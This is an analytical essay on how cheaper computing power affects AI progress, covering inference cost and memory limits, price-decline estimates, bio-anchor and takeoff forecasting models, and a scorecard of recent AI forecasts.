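Doubling a team's compute would hardly distinguish the first two cases, because research progress is too irregular for anyone to tell 1.4× from 1.5×. Cutting compute tenfold would separate all three, but few labs would do that to a good team for long enough to measure the result, perhaps six months. Teams also share ideas, so a team with few chips could copy what a better-equipped one had found, which would make the effect of the cut look smaller than it was.

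Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. A lab could use AI agents instead of people, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would double progress, that would suggest researchers and compute are strict complements.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a convenient first test of how much agents gain from extra GPUs. Researchers could give the same model the same budget for its own running costs, with one, four, eight or 32 GPUs for experiments. Ten runs at each level would cost at most $400,000 at METR's limit of $10,000 a run. Repeating the test with stronger models would be even more informative. If the advantage of having 32 GPUs rather than one grew as the models improved, compute would be becoming the bottleneck, and faster chips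 would be worth more to research each year. A lab would then need to repeat the experiment with much larger training runs to learn whether the same holds for its main models.

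## What cheaper computation makes practical

More computation can make an application practical in three ways. A lab can train a model large enough to do the task, running the model can become cheaper than the task is worth, or the model can become fast enough for live uses such as conversation and robotics. A new chip may help a lot with one of these and very little with another.

### Large enough, cheap enough, fast enough

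Oil companies could not map underground rock in 3D until they had enough computation. Before drilling, they send shock waves into the ground and record the echoes from layers of rock. In the late 1970s geophysicists knew in principle how to turn the echoes into a full 3D map, but the earliest work on the method called the calculation "computationally prohibitive", and companies used flat slices until about 1982. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that about 70% of wells succeed with 3D maps, compared with 30–35% without them. Large neural networks also became practical only once enough computation was available. The two consumer GPUs that trained AlexNet in 2012 would need about 500,000 years at full speed for a training run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP.

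The price at which a model becomes practical depends on the value of the task. If a person can answer a customer's question for $3, a model that costs $5 per answer has no market unless its answers are much better.

Speed matters when a late answer is useless. A forecast of tomorrow's weather has to finish today, and a reply in conversation has to come within a second or so. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, while Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users of a text service expect at least 35. A model that writes 35 tokens a second can easily keep up with speech if it answers directly, but if it first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits almost a minute.

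Faster arithmetic does not remove all of the delay. Epoch AI fitted a performance model to 111 real tests of chips running language models and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, from sources such as passing data between chips and scheduling the work. A robot that corrects its movements ten times a second would have time for about 20 such steps per correction. Developers can get around this by using a smaller model that runs on a single chip, but it may not be able to do the task.

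### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson and colleagues collected decades of data on how well computers performed in five fields and how much computing power they used. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought about the same gain in performance.

| Field | Gain from 10× the computing power | Variation in performance explained | Growth in computing power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
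| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Exploratory oil wells (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

A lead of 242 rating points means that the stronger chess player can expect to score about 80% against the weaker one.

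In chess and weather forecasting, equal gains need ever larger increases in computation because of how the problems are structured. A chess program that considers ten moves at each turn must judge 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. Each extra turn improves play modestly but multiplies the work by ten. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The US model that Thompson and colleagues describe uses blocks 13 km wide. Forecasters would like 1 km blocks with more detail in each, which would need about 2,000 times as much computing power.

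Chip price-performance recently improved by 49% a year, and at that rate a fixed budget buys ten times the computation in about 5.8 years. That tenfold increase improves a temperature forecast by a third of a degree. In chess, the same rate of chip improvement adds about 42 rating points a year. Most of the five fields progressed faster than this only by spending more. When spending levels off, progress slows towards the rate that chips alone can support.

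The figures for variation explained probably overstate the effect of computing power. Algorithms improved over the same decades, so a fit against computing power alone includes part of their effect. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example from chess. A modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached it with vastly more computing power. This is hard to reconcile with a figure that leaves only 12% of the variation for everything except computing power.

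Still, there is a strong case that computing power causes some of the improvement. US weather forecasters test a proposed upgrade by letting a calculation with a one-hour limit run for two hours and checking whether the forecast improves.

The evidence for proteins and oil is much weaker. The protein estimate is based on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed gave enough information to work out the computing power. The oil estimate covers only BP, one of the four companies the team meant to study, and depends on separating two simultaneous trends. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by about 230 percentage points, while the fitted decline from having to drill harder sites would have lowered it by about 290. Because the success rate cannot go above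 100%, opposing effects this large suggest that neither is well measured.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

For language models, researchers can measure the falling price more directly, by asking what it costs to reach the same score on the same test from one year to the next. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for April 2024 to November 2025. Hans Gundlach also led the comparison of transformers and LSTMs described earlier. The method has four steps:

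1. Recover old prices per token from archived copies of a price-comparison website, taking the cheapest provider of each model.
2. Multiply by the number of tokens the model used on a test, which gives the cost of the whole test.
3. Keep only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.
4. Fit a formula in which the logarithm of cost depends on the score and the date. The date term gives the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score.

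Reasoning models often have lower prices per token but generate many more tokens, and measuring the cost of running the whole test accounts for this. Studies that compare prices per token have found much faster declines, partly because they don't count the extra tokens.

The cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4× to 11.5×), and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3× to 26×). Both intervals are wide. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate was 4.7×, but it came from only 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

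To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run, and its price should follow technical progress more closely. Prices for these models fell about 4.6× a year on both tests. Dividing that by the improvement in chips leaves a little over 3× a year for algorithms. The difference between how fast prices fell for open-weight models and for all models gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition.

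| Yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Better chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| More competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The chip figure hardly affects the result. The team treated a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, which implies a gain of 1.43× instead of 1.3×. Algorithms would account for about 3.5× with the 1.3× figure and about 3.1× with Epoch AI's more recent 1.49×.

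The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that set a record for score or cost, the price on the science questions fell only 1.2× a year, less than better chips alone should have delivered. The figure for algorithms is what remains after accounting for chips, so it includes anything else that cut providers' costs, such as software that uses each chip more fully. The rate at which costs fell also varied widely with the score, from 31× a year for the highest scores on the science questions to 1.7× for the lowest.

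Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a newer Epoch AI estimate that prices fall about 13× a year for models that score at least 81.25% on the same science questions. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of ability. All these figures are based on exam questions, so they apply to a paid job only if the model's skill at that job improves and gets cheaper in the same way.

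### From $100 to $1

Suppose a model can already do a task reliably, but at a cost of $100, and customers would pay $1. The cost has to fall 100-fold. If it falls by a factor g each year, this takes

years = log(100) / log(g)

At 5× a year, the answer is 2.9 years. If only chip price-performance improves, at 1.49× a year, it is 11.5 years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 to $1 | Years from $100 to $10 |
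|---|---|---|
| 1.49× (chips alone) | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 1.7× (lowest scores on science questions) | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 5× | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A forecaster who used only the GPU trend would therefore miss the date by more than eight years, assuming the 5× rate continued. That is a large assumption, because *The Price of Progress* covers only 19 months.

An error in estimating how much computation a task needs shifts the forecast date less when costs fall quickly. If the task needs ten times as much as the forecaster thought, the date moves back 5.8 years at the rate of chip improvement alone, but only 1.4 years at 5× a year.

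### Why memory limits a running model

Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to the cost of running a model, because running a model uses a chip differently from training it. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they load the model's weights and stored results for the conversation so far from memory, and do little arithmetic on each number they load.

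Epoch AI calculated the loading and arithmetic times for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack's memory can deliver 576 TB a second, so loading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and one load can serve many users at once. With 870 users, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens, loading weights and stored results takes about 1.3 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes about 0.4 milliseconds. Doubling memory speed would halve the loading time, but doubling the chips' FLOP/s would leave it unchanged.

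Operators use idle arithmetic units to start processing the next users' prompts, so extra FLOP/s is not wasted. With enough short prompts, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. Operators also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks those predictions in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples the speed of text generation.

Because users share hardware, the price of a token also depends on demand. In Epoch's simplified model, which leaves out most real-world losses, a rack generates about 110,000 tokens a second when serving 100 users and about 670,000 when serving 870, so each token costs about a sixth as much at the higher load. An application with few users may therefore stay expensive to run, even on chips that make a popular application cheap.

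For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed the Epoch AI index of capacity for running agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, the index assumes that a model holds 262,000 tokens of earlier context and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. By this measure, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of one H200.

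Nvidia's new Rubin chip scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on the index, close to its 2.4-fold gain in memory speed but well short of its 3.5-fold gain in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia reported gains of 2.5 to 3.7 times in a September inference benchmark, but Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* notes that the Rubin chip draws 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GB300. The gain per watt is therefore 1.5 to 2.3 times.

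When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. No single number will suit every application. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agent tasks differ widely in how much arithmetic they need per byte of memory traffic, and predicts that chips will become more specialised as a result.

### Longer answers and longer tasks

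The best models have become more expensive to use, even as the price of a given level of ability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model of the day on a given test became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the best models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per question. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task on a set of visual puzzles at its most expensive setting.

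Agents work through a task in many steps and reread the whole record of their work at each one, which adds to the computation they need. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the last. That is about 10 million tokens in all, 98% of which it has read before. An agent that takes 200 steps reads about 40 million, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the reading.

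Chips avoid most of the arithmetic on text they have already processed by storing the results, and providers charge much less for that text. But the stored results take up fast memory for as long as the agent works. In very long sessions they no longer fit, so operators have to move them to slower memory and back, as SemiAnalysis describes.

Real usage looks much like the example. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents used about five times as many tokens as people in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored prompts, and agent use had grown 14-fold since February.

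Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate about 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of context, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, a fortieth of the output for 16 times the context. Supply is growing about 3.4× a year, while demand appears to be growing about 10×, though few measures of it are available. If demand keeps outgrowing supply, the price of computation could rise even as chips improve, as GPU rents did in 2026. In that case, Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models and companies to pay more for the best ones.

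Falling prices are a good guide to when a task will become practical if a model can already do it. A task that needs next year's best model may start out far more expensive. If it first becomes possible at $1,000 instead of $100, and prices fall 5× a year, its price will reach $1 about 4.3 years after that model arrives.

### Why thresholds are hard to see in advance

The arithmetic is useful only when we know how capable a model has to be, and often nobody knows that until a model succeeds. For example, in 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or longer to win at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 19 years later.

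Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because its processors were about 100 times better and it used about 75 times as many. A forecaster in 1997 who knew the figure of 7,500, and assumed a machine with as many processors as Deep Blue, would have predicted a win at Go in about 2036. A larger budget brought the win forward by 20 years. But nobody in 1997 could have known the figure, because it depended on a better way of searching through moves, which researchers developed around 2006, and on neural networks that could judge a position. Computing power also explained less of the progress in Go than in the other fields they studied.

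In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years, but Google's sister company Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Brin's forecast did not rest on a chip trend, but at the 62% yearly gain in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, speed rose about elevenfold between 2012 and 2017. The remaining work was to handle rare and dangerous situations and to show that the cars did so safely, and neither had a known requirement in FLOP.

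Chatbots may also have arrived later than the hardware allowed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and large amounts of digital text were available for training. The world's supply of AI computing power has since grown about 1,000-fold. On this account, demand for chatbots drove the growth in chip supply as much as chip supply made chatbots possible.

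Test scores do not solve the problem, because test tasks tend to be self-contained and easy to check. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that real work involves other people, unclear goals and disputes about whether the result is any good. The measurements are also noisy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every seven months, that interval spans more than two years of progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its benchmark index.

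A model that passes every threshold may still wait years for customers, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change.

### Forecasts that could fail

A testable forecast of what faster GPUs will make practical names the task, the judge, the price, the speed and the date in advance. One such forecast is that by December 2028, an AI system will prepare a small company's tax return overnight for $4 or less, and independent accountants will find no more errors in 100 such returns than in 100 prepared by people. "Faster GPUs will make AI accountants practical by 2028" is almost impossible to test, because supporters can always find an accountant who uses AI and critics can always find one who doesn't.

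The price in that example is chosen to distinguish between two theories. A job that costs $100 in December 2026 would cost $4 two years later if its price fell 5× a year, but about $45 if only better chips lowered the price.

Artificial Analysis, the firm whose archived prices Gundlach and colleagues used, now runs a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt of power while answering each one at a set speed (described on Artificial Analysis' *All articles* page). Forecasters can predict this number for the next generation of chips and then check their predictions against the results.

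Keeping one model fixed would show how much of a price fall comes from hardware. Someone could save the weights of an open-weight model from 2026 and pay to run it on the same 100 tasks every six months, using whatever chips are then cheapest. Because the model stays the same, any fall in cost must come from chips, the software that runs them and the rental market. Running the cheapest new model that does the tasks equally well would give the total fall, and the difference between the two falls would be the contribution of better models. The test would cost little more than running the tasks. It would also need evaluators to publish how many tokens each model used and what they cost, which Gundlach and colleagues recommend and few evaluators do.

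## From growth rates to dates, and how such forecasts have fared

Forecasters have also tried to date something much bigger than a cheap tax return: an AI that can do most of the work people do. The sum is the same as for a falling price. If such a system would take T FLOP to train, the largest run today uses C, and compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years to wait = log(T / C) / log(g)

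Growth rates can be measured, but nobody has measured T, so forecasters estimated it from the brain, the only known system with human abilities. The first such forecasts compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s.

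### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked at the cost of training instead of the speed of the machine. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, describes as powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". The method has five steps:

1. Estimate how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020. The most plausible anchors start from the computation a human brain does. They differ in how long a task the system must learn from, because a lesson that lasts a year takes far more computation than one that lasts a second. The largest anchor is all the computation in every animal brain over evolutionary history.
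2. Project how fast computation gets cheaper. Cotra assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, which is 1.32× a year.
3. Project how much a developer would spend on one training run.
4. Project how fast better algorithms lower the requirement. Cotra assumed about 1.3× a year.
5. For each anchor, find the year when a developer could afford the run, then combine the answers, with more weight on the more plausible anchors.

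Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of the weight over the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low. This produces a probability for each year. Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with other forecasters' for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the best-guess settings gave a 46% chance by 2050.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the central anchors were about twelve powers of ten higher. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. At that rate, growing by twelve powers of ten takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 21.6 years, which gives a rough date of 2042. Cotra's median was about ten years later because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.

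When she released the draft, Cotra warned that she had worked mostly on the method's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux" (Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*). People still quoted its 2050s forecast, usually without the warning.

### What Davidson added

In Cotra's method, progress in chips and algorithms does not depend on what AI can already do. Davidson (2023) dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

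Davidson kept Cotra's compute requirement for full automation and added an estimate of how much less partial automation would need. His central guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, and that getting from 1% to 20% would take another factor of 100. AI that does part of the work also speeds up further progress, by helping with research on chips and algorithms and by attracting investment.

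He used a formula from the economics of growth in which each doubling of total research effort brings 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If effort grows by 18% a year, efficiency grows about 1.23× a year (1.18^1.25). If AI systems contribute to the research and effort grows 2.4× a year, efficiency grows about 3× a year.

The feedback greatly speeds up the late stages. At a steady 2.5× a year, the factor of 10,000 would take ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected it to take about three, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The median date for full automation moved proportionally less, from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043 in Davidson's.

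### Which inputs were wrong

In 2025 John Croxton compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and in February 2026 Scott Alexander used the comparison to judge Cotra's forecast as well. Both conclude that AI's inputs grew much faster than the forecasters expected, but they give different figures for those expectations.

| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | Expected in Davidson's default settings, according to Croxton | Measured |
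|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× (implied) | 2.0× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 1.23× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 2.5× | 10.7× |

Expected growth in effective compute and measured growth in physical compute are both given as 3.6, so it is easy to compare the wrong figures. Croxton's lower figure follows from the settings in the online version of Davidson's model, where spending on training grows about 1.9× a year, algorithms improve 1.23×, and chips barely improve until investors notice how valuable AI has become.

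Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation but were badly wrong about algorithms. This is fair to Cotra. Her assumed price-performance growth of 1.32× a year nearly matches the long-run trend for all GPUs, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6× and 10.7× on a logarithmic scale. On Croxton's figures, algorithms account for only about three-fifths of Davidson's gap, because the version of Davidson's model used there also had physical compute growing far too slowly.

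Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by about 1.7× a year, but she assumed a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at an image test but not at a transformative system that does not exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of the model's other three main parts.

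That input alone was enough to make the date wrong. If algorithms improve 3.0× a year and everything else is as Alexander states it, effective compute grows about 8.3× a year. Twelve powers of ten then take 13 years instead of 21.6, which moves the rough estimate from 2042 to 2033.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch's numbers, gives 2030. In Croxton's calculation, the growth rates account for only part of the earlier date. Correcting only those rates moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. A second change, cutting the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP (a factor of 5,000), moved the date to 2032 by itself. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is Croxton's average over several scenarios, some of which have growth slowing down.

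The second change rests on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Croxton thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. So about half of the corrected model's improvement comes from measurements and half from this new guess, which may be better than the earlier one based on the brain.

### How much of the date depends on chips

The table again uses logarithms to split the growth in effective compute among Epoch AI's four sources, first with algorithmic progress at 2.8× a year and then at 10×.

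| Source | Growth per year | Logarithm | Share of growth | Share if algorithms improve 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.41× | 0.34 | 15% | 10% |
| More spending | 1.69× | 0.52 | 23% | 15% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.43 | 18% | 12% |
| Better algorithms and data | 2.8× | 1.03 | 44% | 64% |

These shares are calculated as if the four sources were separate. If better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, part of the 44% belongs to the first three rows. In the extreme case where algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth in compute, chips account for 27% of the total. A forecaster can therefore put the chips' share anywhere from a tenth to just over a quarter.

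Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, which is the size of Davidson's whole gap from 1% to 100%. The next table shows how the date of reaching it shifts when one rate changes and the others stay fixed. The last column assumes that budgets and run lengths have stopped growing, so only chips and algorithms still improve.

| Assumption | Years to the milestone | Years if budgets and run lengths stop growing |
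|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.41× a year, algorithms 2.8× | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Chips 1.26× | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| Chips 1.49× | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Chips stop improving | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| Algorithms 1.3× | 8.8 | 22.8 |
| Algorithms 2× | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Algorithms 10× | 3.8 | 5.2 |

The lowest and highest published rates for GPU performance per dollar, 1.26× and 1.49×, give dates about five months apart. Algorithmic progress of 2× and 10×, both well within the range of published estimates, gives dates three years apart. Even a complete halt in chip progress delays the milestone by only a year, which is less than the delay from assuming Cotra's 1.3× for algorithms.

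Chip progress matters much more in the last column, where a halt causes a delay of more than three years. Budgets can't outgrow the economy forever, so the GPU trend has little effect on forecasts of the next five years but a large effect on forecasts of the 2040s.

Epoch AI built this turning point into a forecasting model in 2023. The requirement depends on how long a text a language model must write before a human judge can reliably tell it from an expert's, and a scaling law converts that length into compute. Each input is a range, and the program simulates thousands of possible futures. It caps spending on one training run at a share of the world economy, with an 80% range of about 0.01% to 1.5%, and also caps algorithmic progress.

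The median date for transformative AI was 2029, and the middle 80% of the simulated futures ran from 2025 to 2084. The probability was 57% by 2030 but rose only to 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Futures with a low compute requirement meet it during the years of fast growth. In the others, spending reaches its ceiling first and progress slows to the pace of chips, algorithms and the economy, so meeting the requirement takes decades. Epoch AI presented the results as an illustration of what the trends imply, not as its own forecast.

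### Two models of what a compute slowdown does

Epoch's model lets spending slow while algorithms keep improving, whereas the compute-slowdown forecast by Whitfill and colleagues links the two. In their equations, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the compute available for experiments and on how advanced the algorithms already are. When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If that fraction is 0.95, an earlier estimate, algorithms improve about 3.7× a year when experiment compute grows 4× a year.

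They also need to estimate how far extra compute lengthens the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. From the Llama and Qwen models they estimate an exponent of 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times the experiments would also eventually bring better algorithms, and with both increases the horizon is 7.7 times as long.

The delay is longer when more progress remains to be made after the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, and in two years the growth rate of compute halves. A milestone eight doublings away would then take 7.3 years instead of 4.7, and one eleven doublings away would take 10.8 years instead of 6.4. This is why the forecast delays month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability but by seven at 80%.

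Whitfill and colleagues tested two of their assumptions. When they added human researchers to the equations, halving compute growth still slowed the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% before. When they assumed diminishing returns to compute, for which the data give weak evidence, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

Time-horizon forecasts are sensitive to growth rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings longer, and at the earlier pace of 218 days per doubling it would arrive 4.8 years after o1. If METR had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would be seven months later. If the doubling time were four months, which forecasters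 have used for the trend since 2024, the date would be more than two years earlier.

The AI Futures Project also starts from time horizons, but its model gives human and AI labour a larger role. In its settings, ten times the experiment compute produces only about 2.5 times the research effort. One of the model's builders ran it with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and no growth in compute after a chosen date. Without that limit, the model predicted that an AI able to do all of a lab's coding would arrive in 2030. The date moved to 2039 when compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, but only to March 2031 when it stopped at the start of 2029, because most of the necessary growth had already happened.

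A compute slowdown causes long delays in both models if it comes early enough. The project's forecast of November 2026 puts the main event before any slowdown. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The group then used several methods to estimate when AI would replace the best human AI researchers.

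| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup that each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

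The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The methods give fairly similar dates, but they share most of their evidence. Nearly all of them use data from Anthropic, and two use staff reports or company figures that outsiders cannot check. If METR's estimate is too high, most of these dates are too early. The first four methods do not account for further acceleration, which would bring their dates forward.

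Some people read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes that remark and adds that Cotra thinks the debate most needs more and better concrete evidence.

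The most direct counter-evidence comes from ordinary work inside the labs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. Naam suspects that benchmarks are weighted toward well-defined tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

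Four months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks that researchers delegate changes as they learn what agents can do. If they delegate harder work as the agents improve, the measured success rate understates the progress. Still, this is the right kind of evidence to collect, because the forecasts for 2027 depend on AI doing real research. If AI can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, that will happen before OpenAI's projected slowdown and make the Whitfill forecast irrelevant. If it still can't by the end of 2028, compute growth will start to slow with most of the necessary progress still to be made, and the long delays will become more likely.

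### How recent forecasts scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months. Many came from a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical questions).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
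| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task done with 80% success at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
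| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd forecast higher scores than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

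Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Overall, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

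Forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment were right, and Todd acknowledges having been one of them. The forecasts that missed were mostly about test scores and revenue, which respond to a better model within months, while GDP and employment respond slowly.

Todd attributes the misses to two causes unrelated to GPUs. First, progress had sped up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates, but the faster trend continued. Second, test scores rise slowly at first, then quickly through the middle range. Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it was as large as one from 10% to 20%.

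This track record is a limited guide to the next forecast. It covers one period in which progress sped up, and many of the misses came from a single surprise, the success of reasoning models. Forecasters who have just learned that they underestimated the pace of progress may now overcorrect, and the 2027 forecasts will be the first real test of whether they do.

### Errors that forecasters repeat

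Many forecasts treat a growth rate as a known constant. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-wrote the forecast of GPU limits, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time. Cotra did let readers change the inputs, but her own distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Ranges don't fully solve the problem, since forecasters also choose them. The AI Futures Project simulated a distribution of futures in August and was surprised by November. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

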